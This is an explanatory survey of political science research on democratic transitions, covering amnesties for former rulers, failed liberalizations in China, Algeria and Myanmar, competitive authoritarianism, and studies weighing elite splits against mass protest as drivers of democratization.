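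Even if Dino's view prevails, it would not apply to killings and torture that ended before August 1979. Brazil's guarantee was much simpler than Chile's, yet it has protected its beneficiaries better. Delay has helped, since more than half of the people prosecutors charged are now dead.

In Spain, Garzón opened an investigation into Franco-era disappearances in 2008. The Supreme Court tried him for exceeding his powers and acquitted him in 2012, but held that the amnesty was among the obstacles to his investigation. The Democratic Memory Law of 2022 required courts to interpret the amnesty in accordance with international law but did not repeal it.

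### How often democracies inherit their rulers' constitutions

Albertus and Menaldo examined 122 transitions to democracy since 1800 and found that 80 of the new democracies, or 66 percent, began with a constitution adopted under the dictatorship. The share after 1950 was 70 percent. Twenty-six of the 80 later replaced these constitutions. Only twelve democracies passed major amendments that reduced the old elite's advantages, and 36 made no amendments. Large changes usually came after the most powerful members of the old regime had died.

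Democracies with inherited constitutions redistributed less than those that wrote their own, and gave ordinary citizens less representation. On most of the economic measures, Albertus and Menaldo found no statistically significant difference between democracies with inherited constitutions and dictatorships. They cite South Africa, where the outgoing government obtained a share of power for five years and job protection for soldiers, police and civil servants, who were mostly white. Inequality there was higher two decades later than at the end of apartheid, though the guarantees are only one of many possible reasons.

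Former rulers also fared better under inherited constitutions. New democracies exiled, imprisoned or killed 19 of 113 dictators who held office just before the transition. A democracy with an inherited constitution was 25 percent less likely to punish such a ruler, with other characteristics held constant. Albertus and Menaldo report that rulers protected by such a constitution lived 5.1 percent longer after leaving office. Their regression table implies that they lived about two-thirds longer, because the coefficient of 0.512 applies to the logarithm of years. Both figures may be unreliable because the analysis left out former dictators who were still alive in 2016.

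A more serious limit of the finding on punishment is that the data record a ruler's fate for only one year after he leaves office, so Chun and Pinochet both count as unpunished. The finding therefore shows only that inherited constitutions are associated with rulers avoiding punishment during that first year. That year may matter most to a ruler deciding whether to leave, but the finding cannot show that the protection lasts.

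The classification of constitutions is also rough, because it depends on when a country adopted one. South Korea counts as having inherited its rulers' constitution, though the opposition helped to negotiate the 1987 text. Spain also counts, although it replaced the inherited rules within about a year, while Portugal does not, despite its Council of the Revolution. Strong rulers are also better able both to impose a constitution and to avoid punishment, so the constitution's apparent effect may be due to their strength. Albertus and Menaldo partly address this by taking the type of dictatorship into account, and the result holds, though with weaker statistical support.

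*Constitutional Change and Democratization* (2018) is more favorable to bargains among elites. It presents statistical evidence that constitutions based on inclusive agreements improve rights protection and limits on government in their early years. The two findings are compatible because an agreement that includes the opposition differs from a text the rulers wrote alone.

### Are guarantees necessary, and do trials deter later exits?

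Chile offers the strongest evidence for guarantees, because the constitution's protections gave the commanders a reason to refuse Pinochet's decree. But in South Korea, Chun's government accepted a direct election without any legal immunity, so a good chance of winning can sometimes replace a guarantee.

Guarantees also have drawbacks after the transition. Sampaio and colleagues argue that impunity for the dictatorship encouraged later attacks on Brazilian democracy, including the storming of government buildings in January 2023. They note that politicians soon proposed an amnesty for those involved in that attack too. The connection is plausible but hard to test in one country, and Brazil's courts convicted the plotters while the 1979 amnesty was still in force.

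Argentina's military had little ability to set terms when it left power after defeat in the Falklands, and a court convicted former junta leaders in 1985. When prosecutions spread to lower ranks, officers rebelled, and Congress restricted further trials. Argentina later annulled those restrictions, and its courts have since convicted hundreds of people. Delaying trials can therefore make them safer for a new democracy, but a ruler who understands this will put less trust in any promise he receives.

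Two studies test whether prosecutions make other rulers cling to power. Daniel Krcmaric's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018) found that leaders responsible for atrocities became less likely to go into exile after Pinochet's arrest, when a foreign refuge no longer seemed safe. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright's *Human Rights Prosecutions and Autocratic Survival* (2015) found that when neighboring countries put human rights abusers on trial, dictatorships built around one person became less likely to democratize. It found no such effect in other dictatorships.

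Escribà-Folch and Wright attribute the difference to the protection each kind of ruler can expect to keep after leaving power. Officers can rely on the army, and party leaders on a party that may win elections, but a personal ruler's protection usually ends with his rule. Albertus and Menaldo's results support this explanation, since new democracies punished personal rulers far more often than other dictators. A believable guarantee is therefore hardest to devise for personal rulers, who are also the rulers most frightened by trials abroad.

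## Splits and openings that did not lead to democracy

The eight countries examined so far all became democracies, which is largely why scholars know them so well. Successes alone cannot show whether a split among rulers makes democracy more likely, because failed openings may begin with splits just as often. Suppose that 36 of 40 successful openings and 54 of 60 failed ones began with a split. The share would be 90 percent in both groups, so splits would not help anyone predict which openings succeed.

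### How 383 openings ended

In *Episodes of liberalization in autocracies*, Wilson, Medzihorsky and colleagues (2022) counted both the openings that led to democracy and those that did not. They used the Episodes of Regime Transformation dataset, which tracks each country's score on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy based on expert ratings. An episode begins in an autocracy when the index rises by at least 0.01 in a year, and counts only if the total rise reaches 0.1. It ends when the index falls substantially, when five years pass without a further rise, or when the regime becomes a closed autocracy. The table shows how the 383 episodes between 1900 and 2019 ended.

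| Outcome | What happened | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic transition | The country held an election under democratic conditions and the winner took office | 145 | 38% |
| Reverted liberalization | The country lost much of what it had gained | 123 | 32% |
| Stabilized electoral autocracy | Reform stopped short of democracy and the regime settled there | 87 | 23% |
| Preempted transition | The country briefly met the standard for democracy but lost it before a founding election | 16 | 4% |
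| Unfinished in 2019 | | 12 | 3% |

Of the finished episodes, 39 percent led to democracy. Most openings after the Second World War failed, while most of those that began from the mid-1970s succeeded. Since about the end of the Cold War, the numbers of successes and failures have been roughly equal. Spain, Brazil, Poland and the other countries examined so far therefore come from the most favorable period.

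Wilson and colleagues suggest that the main threat to an opening is people who take drastic measures, such as military action, to stop it. Yet only about a quarter of the reverted episodes ended with a coup, so most failed in other ways.

Conditions just before an episode, such as income and how widely power was spread among social groups, predicted its outcome well. Given one success and one failure chosen at random, the models gave the success a higher predicted chance of succeeding more than 87 percent of the time. The same factors did little to explain why openings began. The models deliberately left out protests and included no measure of splits among the rulers, so they do not test O'Donnell and Schmitter's claim that openings begin with such splits.

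The dataset is also better for counting outcomes than for showing who moved first, because of how it dates openings. A country list in the appendix to *The Institutional Order of Liberalization* dates Portugal's opening to 1970 and South Korea's to 1976, when Caetano and Park Chung-hee were still in power. The list omits China because its rulers divided in 1989 but reunited before they had opened the regime.

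### China, 1989

Students occupied Tiananmen Square in Beijing in the spring of 1989, and the Communist Party's leaders disagreed over how to respond. *June Fourth* (2021), a history of the protests, describes a clash between Zhao Ziyang, the party's general secretary, and Prime Minister Li Peng. Zhao argued for a more open press and for democratic and legal solutions. The students began a hunger strike shortly before Mikhail Gorbachev's visit in May, and millions of Beijing residents came out to support them.

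On May 17 Deng Xiaoping, the country's most powerful leader, called the party's five-member Standing Committee to his home. According to Su's *Deadly Decision in Beijing*, several participants later agreed that the committee decided on martial law at Deng's urging. Accounts differ on the members' positions. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that Li and Yao Yilin favored martial law, that two members wavered, and that only Zhao was willing to vote no. The National Security Archive's *New Documents Reveal U.S. Perceptions* cites smuggled party documents that describe the committee as deadlocked. A deadlock would have done little to help Zhao, because Deng chaired the commission that commanded the army.

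Zhao refused to carry out martial law, and Deng replaced him with Jiang Zemin, the party secretary in Shanghai. Deng's supporters accused Zhao of splitting the leadership and revealing the split to outsiders, as *Party Chief's Downfall a Central Act in Tiananmen Drama* recounts. Students and residents held back the troops for two weeks. On the night of June 3, soldiers authorized to shoot entered Beijing, and most observers believe they killed many hundreds of people.

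At least one senior officer, Major General Xu Qinxian of the 38th Group Army, which he commanded, refused to take part. A six-hour recording of his trial by a military court appeared online in November 2025. He told the court that the students were mixed in with the public, according to Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025). His superiors replaced him, and his army entered Beijing under other officers. In Przeworski's terms, too few insiders joined him to reach the threshold.

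China had a divided leadership and enormous crowds, but the softliners did not control the troops. Jaruzelski's threat to resign had worked in Poland in January 1989 because his allies ran the army and the police, whereas Zhao had no such threat to make. The crowds could delay the soldiers but could not protect him once the army's commander had decided to remove him.

### Algeria, 1988 to 1992

The National Liberation Front (FLN) had governed Algeria since independence from France in 1962. Riots broke out in October 1988, and the army killed hundreds of people. In 1989, President Chadli Bendjedid introduced a new constitution that ended the FLN's monopoly on power. His opening went further than Zhao's proposals because it let opposition parties compete for national power.

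The Islamic Salvation Front, a new party that wanted an Islamic state, won the local elections of June 1990. In the first round of the parliamentary election in December 1991, it took 188 of the 231 seats decided, with about 47 percent of the valid vote. A second round in January would almost certainly have given it a majority. Army commanders made Chadli resign, canceled the second round and later banned the party. The civil war that followed killed perhaps 100,000 people or more.

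In Algeria, neither the regime nor the opposition could give the other a believable guarantee. Chadli had opened the regime without any agreement on what election winners could do to the losing side, and he could not commit the army to accept the result. The Islamic Salvation Front had moderates, but one of its best-known leaders, Ali Belhadj, openly rejected democracy. Officers therefore had reason to doubt any promise the party made, though they also had privileges to defend.

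The electoral law increased the danger to them. Majority rule turned a lead in votes into a much larger lead in seats, as in Poland's Senate election. Under proportional representation, the Islamic Salvation Front would have won about 47 percent of the seats and needed partners to form a majority.

*The Institutional Order of Liberalization* lists two consecutive failed openings in Algeria. The 1990 opening reverted, and the one between 1995 and 1998 ended in a stable electoral autocracy.

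### Myanmar, 2011 to 2021

Myanmar's generals wrote guarantees for themselves into the 2008 constitution before they opened the regime. It let the commander in chief appoint a quarter of parliament and choose the ministers of defense, home affairs and border affairs. Major amendments needed more than three-quarters of the votes. Officers held 166 of the 664 seats in the two houses, so such an amendment needed 499 votes, one more than the number of elected members.

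Thein Sein, a retired general, became president of Myanmar in 2011. He freed political prisoners, relaxed censorship and let the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi run for parliament. In the panel discussion *Reconsidering the Transition Paradigm* (Diamond, Fukuyama and colleagues, 2014), Larry Diamond saw hardliners and softliners on both sides. He thought the country could reach democracy only by changing the constitution, which would require a pact with the military. Francis Fukuyama called Myanmar the only recent transition that elites had led through a pact.

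Suu Kyi's party won the 2015 election by a landslide and formed a government. In 2020 it tried to reduce the military's share of seats, but the officers in parliament blocked the change. The party won again that November, by a larger margin. On February 1, 2021, the army alleged fraud, arrested Suu Kyi and took power.

The constitution had protected the officers as they intended, and the elected government had removed none of their powers. Such protection gave Chile's commanders a reason to accept a lost vote, but Myanmar's commanders had stronger protection and overturned the vote anyway. One possible reason is that General Min Aung Hlaing, the commander in chief, was due to retire within months, so guarantees for the army may not have reassured him about his own future. The reserved powers also kept the soldiers and police outside the elected government's control, which made the coup easier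 to carry out.

### When splits lead to liberalization

Adrián del Río and Masaaki Higashijima tested whether divisions in a ruling group lead to liberalization, including cases in which no liberalization followed. They used panel matching, which compares later changes in countries that experienced a split with those in similar countries that did not. For example, if a democracy index rose by 0.06 after splits and by 0.01 in the matched countries, the estimated effect of a split would be 0.05. The method can correct only for differences that researchers observe. If insiders quarreled because they privately expected unrest, the estimated effect of the split would include the effect of the unrest.

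Splits encouraged liberalization, but less so where the ruling party had grown out of a national struggle, as Taiwan's KMT had. According to PoliSciData, leaders of such parties can reward the military to keep it loyal while they repress or exclude their opponents. A dissenting faction then has little chance of winning over the army, and its potential allies among the public face greater danger.

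Higashijima (2025) writes in *Three Potential Factors Fueling Democratic Breakdown in the Global South* that divisions in government and the public dissent that follows tend to encourage liberalization only when the ruler has failed to build a stable alliance with the military.

China fits this finding well, because its Communist Party came to power through civil war and kept the army loyal in 1989. Algeria fits only in part. The FLN also came from an armed struggle, but its president opened the regime and the army closed it again. Myanmar's officers approved the opening themselves, so their loyalty to the old order prevented democracy but not liberalization.

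According to David Waldner's summary, the political scientist Jason Brownlee argues from a study of four countries that authoritarian regimes are stable where a ruling party keeps conflict among elites under control. Some rulers dismantle their own parties because they fear that opponents will use them as a base. Conflicts then have no outlet inside the regime, and softliners emerge who may lead a transition.

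### Carothers and the transition paradigm

By the 1990s, American aid officials were treating the sequence of split, opening and democracy as a general rule. Thomas Carothers, a specialist in democracy aid, attacked this habit in an article that changed the debate. Carothers (2002), in *The End of the Transition Paradigm*, identified five assumptions behind it:

- Any country moving away from dictatorship is moving toward democracy.
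- Democratization happens in stages. Hardliners and softliners divide during an opening, the regime then collapses and gives way to an elected government, and democracy slowly becomes secure.
- Regular elections make a government legitimate and also lead to further democratic reform.
- Wealth, history and institutions matter little compared with the decisions of political elites.
- The country already has a working state.

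Carothers compared these assumptions with the record of nearly 100 countries that officials called transitional. Fewer than 20 were clearly becoming well-functioning democracies or still making progress. Most of the others were in what he called a "gray zone", with elections and some room for opposition but serious democratic failings.

He described two common patterns in the gray zone. Under "feckless pluralism", parties alternate in office but voters regard all of them as corrupt and ineffective, as in Nepal and much of Latin America. Under "dominant-power politics", one group uses the state's money, jobs, media and police to keep winning. He placed Algeria in the second category.

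He found a success rate about half that of Wilson and colleagues because he set a higher standard. They counted a country as a success after one democratic election, while he asked how well its democracy was working.

Carothers also argued that Taiwan, South Korea and Mexico did not follow the expected stages. In his account, an organized opposition, rather than softliners in the regime, led the push for change over several elections. This describes Taiwan's opposition well but understates Lee Teng-hui's part in opening national elections. It fits South Korea less well, because the government gave way after a few weeks of protest.

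O'Donnell answered Carothers in *Debating the Transition Paradigm* (2002). According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forum on The End of the Transition Paradigm* (2002), he argued that scholars had written about transitions more subtly than the aid officials Carothers described. His book with Schmitter supports this claim, since it allowed for transitions that end in another dictatorship. In the same forum, the Georgian scholar Ghia Nodia defended the paradigm as a way to measure how far a country was from democracy, while Kenneth Wollack and Gerald Hyman defended aid programs built on it.

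In the 2014 discussion, Donald Horowitz agreed with Carothers that aid organizations had too readily equated elections with democracy. He thought scholars had made a similar mistake by treating pacts and splits as universal requirements, and pointed out that Indonesia democratized without pacts. Diamond thought Carothers had given too much weight to starting conditions. He thought the only absolute requirements were a reasonably coherent state and a set of elites who decide, for whatever reason, that democracy serves their interests.

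### Why hybrid regimes last

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way agreed that observers should stop describing such countries as unfinished democracies. In *Competitive Authoritarianism* (2010), they defined a type of hybrid regime in which competition is "real but unfair". Opponents use elections to compete seriously for power, but rulers abuse the state to gain a large advantage. Opposition parties can campaign openly and sometimes win, which separates these regimes from full dictatorships. But the rulers violate at least one of three conditions for democracy: free elections, civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field.

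Much of the abuse is less visible than ballot fraud and weakens the opposition without driving it underground. In Mexico, the ruling party reportedly took $1 billion in illegal state funds during the early 1990s. In Croatia, officials had brought more than 230 libel suits against independent newspapers by 1997.

Przeworski's liberalization game suggests that half-open regimes are unstable, because the opposition will use its new freedom to organize against them. But such a regime can last if the opposition expects to gain more from unfair elections than from rebellion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding office is worth 100 and the opposition has a 20 percent chance of winning an unfair election. An uprising would have a 30 percent chance of success, but the opposition would lose 20 from the fighting whether or not it won. Competing is then worth 20 and rebelling 10, so the opposition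 competes.

The ruler's expected value from the unfair election is 80. A fair election, which the opposition would win 60 percent of the time, is worth 40 to him. If he banned the opposition, he would certainly keep office but lose 25 in foreign aid and trade, which leaves 75. He therefore keeps the unfair election. If the foreign penalty fell to 10, the ban would be worth 90 and he would impose it.

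Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, recount that international pressure made Hun Sen allow competitive elections in Cambodia in the 1990s. As Western pressure weakened and China offered support, he banned the main opposition party and jailed or exiled its leaders.

Of the 35 competitive authoritarian regimes that Levitsky and Way identified in the early 1990s, 15 were democracies in 2019, 15 were competitive authoritarian and only five had become more closed. There were 32 competitive authoritarian regimes in 2019, because new cases had replaced many of those that left the category.

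Levitsky and Way attribute this persistence partly to the continued appeal of elections and partly to the weakness of many states. Some rulers would like to end competition but cannot rely on their police, army or party to do it. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and brought down President Kurmanbek Bakiyev. But removing a ruler need not change the type of regime. In Georgia, Madagascar and Zambia, new authoritarian governments replaced the autocratic ones that fell.

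Foreign pressure also affects whether elites divide. Levitsky and Way note that business leaders, officers and other elites broke with the government after a presidential coup in Guatemala in 1993 and a stolen election in the Dominican Republic in 1994. These elites had reason to fear losing American support. When President Juan Orlando Hernández of Honduras won a disputed second term, the Trump administration stayed silent, and Honduran elites felt little pressure to abandon him.

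In a hybrid regime, insiders who break away can appeal directly to voters. Hungary was on Levitsky and Way's 2019 list because Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had packed the constitutional court, taken control of much of the media and redrawn electoral districts. His main challenger, Péter Magyar, belonged to the ruling party's circle until he broke with it in 2024. Orbán lost the April 2026 election.

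## Who drives transitions: types and evidence from many countries

Researchers who ask whether rulers or crowds drive transitions often classify the same country in opposite ways. Their statistics depend on these classifications.

### Types of transition

Spaniards drew the oldest distinction, between reform and rupture, in the mid-1970s. By this test Portugal had a rupture and the other seven countries had reforms, so the distinction is of little use for understanding how Taiwan differed from Poland.

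In 1991 Terry Lynn Karl and Philippe Schmitter proposed a grid that classifies transitions by whether elites or masses had the upper hand and whether they relied mainly on compromise or on force.

| | Compromise | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Elites lead | Pact | Imposition |
| Masses lead | Reform | Revolution |

In Karl and Schmitter's typology, rulers impose a transition when they set its terms alone and could use force against anyone who objects, even if no blood is shed. "Reform" refers to change that mass movements win without an armed uprising, which is nearly the reverse of the term's Spanish meaning. Welsh (1994) notes that Karl and Schmitter meant these as ideal types, which real cases only approximate.

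Huntington's *How Countries Democratize* divides transitions into three types. In a transformation, rulers take the lead. In a replacement, the opposition takes the lead and the regime falls. In a transplacement, the two sides act together.

Haggard, Kaufman and Teo (2016), in *Distributive Conflict and Regime Change*, focus more narrowly on economic conflict. In a distributive conflict transition, as they define it, poorer groups, or organizations acting for them, mobilize over economic grievances and threaten the rulers' hold on power. The threat must also oust the rulers or make repression so burdensome that they give way. Haggard, Kaufman and Teo call all other transitions elite-led. In most of these, rival elites displace the rulers, the rulers start the change themselves to preempt trouble, or the rulers respect elections and limits that they wrote into law earlier.

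The table's second column applies Karl and Schmitter's grid to each stage of a transition. The other columns give the original classifications by Huntington and by Haggard and colleagues.

| Country | Karl and Schmitter's grid, by stage | Huntington | Haggard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Imposition in 1976, pact from 1977 | Transformation | Before their period |
| Portugal | Coup in 1974, close to revolution in 1975, pact in 1976 | Replacement | Before their period |
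| Brazil | Imposition from 1974, pact in 1984 | Transformation | Distributive conflict |
| Chile | Imposition until 1988, pact in 1989 | Transformation | Elite-led, mixing all three paths |
| South Korea | Reform in June 1987, pact in September | Transplacement | Distributive conflict |
| Taiwan | Imposition in 1987, partial pact in 1990 | Transformation | Elite-led, preemptive |
| Poland | Reform in 1988, pact in 1989 | Transplacement | Distributive conflict |
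| Hungary | Imposition in 1988, pact and then referendum in 1989 | Transformation | Elite-led, preemptive |

None of the eight countries fits a single type throughout its transition, which is why classifications of Brazil differ. Huntington's label describes a process that General Geisel began in 1974, when the opposition was weak. Haggard and colleagues classify the decision that completed the transition, which they identify as the military's acceptance of the electoral college vote in January 1985. By then there had been years of strikes and the rallies for direct elections, and politicians had defected from the ruling party. Both descriptions are accurate, but a researcher who can use only one label must choose which moment to classify.

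Many datasets, such as the one described in the *ARTT Users Manual* (2017), allow only one type of transition for each country. For a newly independent state, the ARTT dataset records the regime type of the larger state that the country had belonged to. It therefore gives Estonia the Soviet Union's regime type, regardless of what Estonian communists and nationalists were doing.

### The case for elites

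Those who think elites drive transitions argue that a united army can nearly always defeat an unarmed crowd, as it did in Beijing in 1989, so something must first divide or persuade its commanders. Protesters rarely have the means to do this, while a general or minister who changes sides brings with him the part of the state he controls.

Rulers have also opened their regimes under little pressure. Haggard and colleagues found no organized opposition inside Cape Verde when its ruling party legalized other parties in 1990. The party wanted to please foreign donors and expected to win the first election, but it lost. In Bhutan, the monarchy introduced democracy despite objections from politicians and civil society.

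Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, suggest that weak opposition can even make an opening more likely. Rulers who face little pressure have time to design institutions that give them a veto, or to build parties that can win votes through patronage. Slater and Wong apply similar reasoning to ruling parties in their theory of conceding from strength.

### The case for crowds

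The opposing argument is that rulers would have had no reason to divide if nobody had threatened them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built the best-known model of this kind, in which the poor can threaten revolution only occasionally. Rulers could buy them off, but everyone knows that the payments may stop once the threat passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise of continued redistribution believable, because democracy is hard to reverse. The model does not need a split, since even a united elite would concede if it feared revolution enough and considered repression too damaging.

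Elisabeth Jean Wood added business owners to the argument in *An Insurgent Path to Democracy* (2001). She argued that long insurgencies by poor people in South Africa and El Salvador changed what economic elites wanted, until they preferred a settlement to continued repression. Haggard and colleagues, drawing on Wood, describe how conflict in South Africa spread through the townships and workplaces, investment fell, and the main business organizations began to press for reform. Business leaders traveled abroad to meet exiled leaders of the African National Congress, the main liberation movement. The uprising had already divided the elite by then, so an account that began with those trips would miss the cause of the split.

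Ruth Berins Collier made a similar case for labor in *Paths toward Democracy* (1999). She argued that scholars of the recent transitions had concentrated on leaders and overlooked unions, which had weakened some regimes before any opening and widened openings that other regimes meant to control. Events in Bolivia support her argument. A hunger strike by four miners' wives set off a mass movement that wrecked General Banzer's plan to stay in power through a rigged election. According to Haggard and colleagues, miners and peasants then led the resistance to one military government after another until 1982.

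In Argentina, pressure from labor and divisions within the junta had been reinforcing each other for at least a year by the time of the defeat in the Falklands, and the war made both worse. Haggard and colleagues report that the unions had united against the government during the economic crisis of 1981. The junta invaded the islands partly to divert this pressure and partly to ease tension between its own hardliners and softliners. After the defeat, protests resumed and the navy and air force left the junta.

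### Economic conflict in about half of transitions

Haggard and Kaufman tested the argument about the poor on every transition between 1980 and 2000 in two widely used datasets. For each one, they identified the decision by which the rulers conceded or withdrew and judged whether economic conflict from below had driven it. They found such conflict in 55 percent of the transitions in one dataset and 58 percent in the other. They defined it broadly, which favored the theory, counting ethnic and regional conflicts as well as class conflicts, and including movements in which the middle class predominated.

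The later version with Teo covers 1980 to 2008 and marks cases as doubtful when few poor people had taken part, when grievances were mainly political or national, or when foreign pressure may have mattered more.

| Source of the list of transitions | Transitions | Distributive conflict | Elite-led | Distributive cases marked doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheibub, Gandhi and Vreeland | 79 | 42 (53%) | 37 (47%) | 17 |
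| Polity | 73 | 36 (49%) | 37 (51%) | 13 |

If all the doubtful cases were reclassified as transitions without distributive conflict, the share with such conflict would fall to about 32 percent in both lists. A stricter standard for democracy also lowers the share. In the earlier study, a transition required a Polity score of at least 6 on a scale from −10 to 10. With a cutoff of 8, the share fell from 58 to 42 percent.

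The results also contradict Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that rulers in very unequal countries will choose repression, because they would lose so much under democracy. Nearly 30 percent of the transitions took place in the most unequal third of developing countries. By one measure of income inequality, three-quarters of those transitions involved distributive conflict. Rulers challenged by the poor in these countries gave way more often than the theory predicts.

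Some of the transitions classed as elite-led in these figures involved mass protests. Demonstrators in Belgrade forced Slobodan Milošević from power in 2000, yet Haggard and colleagues class Serbia as elite-led because the protesters were angry about a stolen election. They also class Czechoslovakia in 1989 as elite-led, despite the crowds on Wenceslas Square. They count Armenia as a distributive case, although they found that economic grievances had little to do with the movement there, which was directed mainly against neighboring Azerbaijan. Their test is therefore evidence against one explanation of why people protest and why rulers respond, but it does not show how often protest of any kind was necessary.

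### Treisman on choice and error

To find out what rulers intended, Treisman collected 316 episodes of democratization between 1800 and 2015, using eight definitions, and dropped 46 that did not match any real reform. For each of the remaining 270, he wrote a summary from histories, memoirs, newspapers and diplomatic cables. He judged, on a five-point scale, whether the evidence fit each of five theories in which rulers choose democracy deliberately, and whether the rulers had made mistakes that contributed to the outcome.

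| How democratization came about | Average share | Range across the eight definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers chose it, with no clear mistake | 23% | 14–31% |
| Rulers fell without a clear mistake | 3% | 1–6% |
| At least one mistake by rulers contributed | 74% | 67–85% |

At least one of the five theories fit 29 percent of cases on average, and some of these also involved mistakes. Rustow's theory, in which rival groups compromise after a long and inconclusive struggle, fit the most cases, 12 to 24 percent, including Poland in 1989. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory fit about 5 percent, probably including South Korea. Treisman found popular mobilization in 75 to 84 percent of all cases, but some other part of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory was usually missing. For example, new rulers had taken over before the reforms, or the protests were unrelated to redistribution.

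In Treisman's data, only 3 to 8 percent of cases fit a theory in which one elite group gives people the vote in order to defeat another. This is weak support for the idea that factions deliberately use democracy to win allies. But it does not count against O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, in which softliners usually want a limited opening and then lose control of it. Treisman would count a softliner who sought popular allies and got more change than he wanted as a ruler who made a mistake.

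Some of the rulers' mistakes that Treisman identifies also cause splits. The most common of these was alienating the army or security services, which contributed to 19 to 30 percent of democratizations. Avoidable quarrels with civilian supporters contributed to 12 to 22 percent, including some of the same cases. Treisman's results therefore help explain why ruling groups divide, and are consistent with the claim that divisions matter.

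Whether Spain's democratization looks like a mistake or a plan depends on whose choices one examines. Treisman attributes it to a mistake because Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and let Suárez rise. But Juan Carlos and Suárez later chose reform deliberately, so a scholar who started in July 1976, rather than with Franco's arrangements for his succession, would see a plan.

A second reader classified 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources and agreed with Treisman on all 12 that he had attributed to mistakes. This agreement makes it less likely that the result reflects only Treisman's judgment, but both readers knew how each episode had ended. Treisman also studied only successful transitions, so he cannot estimate how much such mistakes raise a dictator's risk of losing power, and he makes no general causal claim.

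### Mobilization worked mainly between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s

Statistical studies that compare dictatorships with and without protest have generally found that mass mobilization makes democracy more likely. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) confirmed this for 1900 to 2019 as a whole, then asked whether the effect had changed over that period.

They counted a transition when a country rose above 0.4 on a 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy. Their measure of mobilization covered campaigns with at least 1,000 participants that demanded democracy or democratic reforms, plus the two years after each campaign, since elections often take time to arrange. They estimated each dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming democratic, controlling for income, population and how long it had been authoritarian.

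Dahl and colleagues found that a model with a constant effect of mobilization fit the data badly. Allowing that effect to change over time improved a standard measure of fit by about 17 points, while allowing the effect of income, population or the regime's age to change improved it by less than five. The effect of mobilization was indistinguishable from zero for most of the twentieth century. It became clearly positive in the early 1980s, peaked just before 2000 and lost statistical significance around 2014.

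Dahl and colleagues had to reclassify more than 20 randomly chosen successes as failures before the peak flattened noticeably, so a few famous successes do not account for it. The later decline is less certain, because it would have been substantially smaller if about ten of the failures after 2010 had been successes. The absence of a detectable effect before the 1980s is also weaker evidence of no effect than it may seem, because there were fewer campaigns then and the estimates are imprecise.

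Through most of the century, rulers who faced mass campaigns were more likely to lose office, and after 1945 they also faced more coup attempts. These upheavals seldom led to democracy, because another authoritarian leader usually took over. The link between mass campaigns and coup attempts had faded by the mid-1990s, and the link with rulers losing office had faded by about 2010.

Dahl and colleagues checked several explanations against these dates, and most did not fit. Campaigns were shrinking and involving fewer social groups during the years when they worked best. The dictatorships that faced them in the 1980s and 1990s were poorer than other dictatorships, which should have made democracy less likely. Physical repression was lower in the 2010s than in the 1980s. The peak remains when Europe is left out, and the decline remains when the Middle East and North Africa are left out.

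Dahl and colleagues think the answer probably lies in what elites stood to gain from reform and how foreign powers affected those gains. As the Cold War wound down, Washington worried less about what free elections might bring, Gorbachev stopped protecting communist parties, and lenders to African governments sometimes required political reform. Later, Western governments put counterterrorism first, and China offered dictators another source of support. Dahl and colleagues call this evidence suggestive because they could not measure elites' incentives across so many countries.

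Mass protest and splits among rulers may be parts of one explanation, in which protest leads to democracy when it gives insiders a reason both to break with the ruler and to prefer elections to a new strongman. In Egypt in 2011, the generals abandoned President Hosni Mubarak but did not give up military rule, and in 2013 they removed his elected successor.

Six of the eight countries became democracies during this unusual period, and the other two, Spain and Portugal, did so shortly before it. Conclusions from these cases about what protest can achieve may not apply to dictatorships today.

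### Do splits come before protests or after them?

Del Río's *Under pressure?* (2025) combines worldwide data on political and military divisions with data on protest campaigns from 1970 to 2022 to explain why anyone would leave a dictator who can offer money and posts for an opposition that can offer neither. Protests led to defections when they were nonviolent and included several social groups. Del Río's explanation is that a politician who joined such a movement could hope to win votes in later elections. Civilian defections more often pushed rulers into democratic reforms, while military defections more often brought down the regime abruptly.

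Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi studied defection without an uprising in *Elite Defection under Autocracy* (2019). They followed 4,291 candidates of Russia's ruling party and found more defections where the regime shared offices with the opposition or restricted its own members' access to rewards. Politicians with a personal following or business connections were the most likely to leave, since they could manage without the party. These disputes were over spoils and did not liberalize the regime.

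Ruling groups can therefore divide without protest, but protest gives defectors a movement to join. Del Río and Higashijima's finding that splits encourage liberalization supports the other half of the sequence. In Brazil, the generals' opening made the rallies for direct elections possible, and the rallies in turn helped to divide the ruling party.

The way splits are measured may make protest seem to come first more often than it did. Researchers can date a resignation or a speech, but not a private argument between two generals. Insiders have good reason to keep quiet until protest makes it safer to speak, so many divisions will be recorded later than they began. Searching memoirs and secret minutes for earlier quarrels has the opposite bias, toward finding that splits came first.

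Reverse causation is harder to remove. People may protest because they sense that a regime is already weak. Suppose researchers have 100 yearly observations of weak regimes and 100 of strong ones. Whether or not people protest, weak regimes become democracies in 10 percent of years and strong ones never do. If people protest in 80 of the weak years and 20 of the strong ones, eight transitions will follow the 100 years with protest and two will follow the 100 years without, so protest will seem to quadruple the chance of democracy.

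Dahl and colleagues answer that nonviolent campaigns often arise in unfavorable conditions, and that they see no reason why this bias should have grown in the 1980s and shrunk after 2010. This is a better defense of their finding that the effect changed over time than of their estimate of its size in any one period. Even as a defense of the change it is incomplete, because a single event can weaken governments and prompt protest in many countries at once. When the Soviet Union withdrew its guarantee in the late 1980s, it weakened several communist governments and encouraged their opponents to demonstrate in the same months.

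Researchers also disagree about when transitions happened. The two lists that Haggard and colleagues used contain 79 and 73 transitions, but only 36 appear in both with dates no more than two years apart. One list dates Taiwan's transition to 1992 and the other to 1996. A researcher looking for protest or a split shortly before the transition would examine Lee Teng-hui's struggle with his party rivals if using the 1992 date, and the election held under the threat of Chinese missiles if using the 1996 date.

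### Does the type of transition affect how long democracy lasts?

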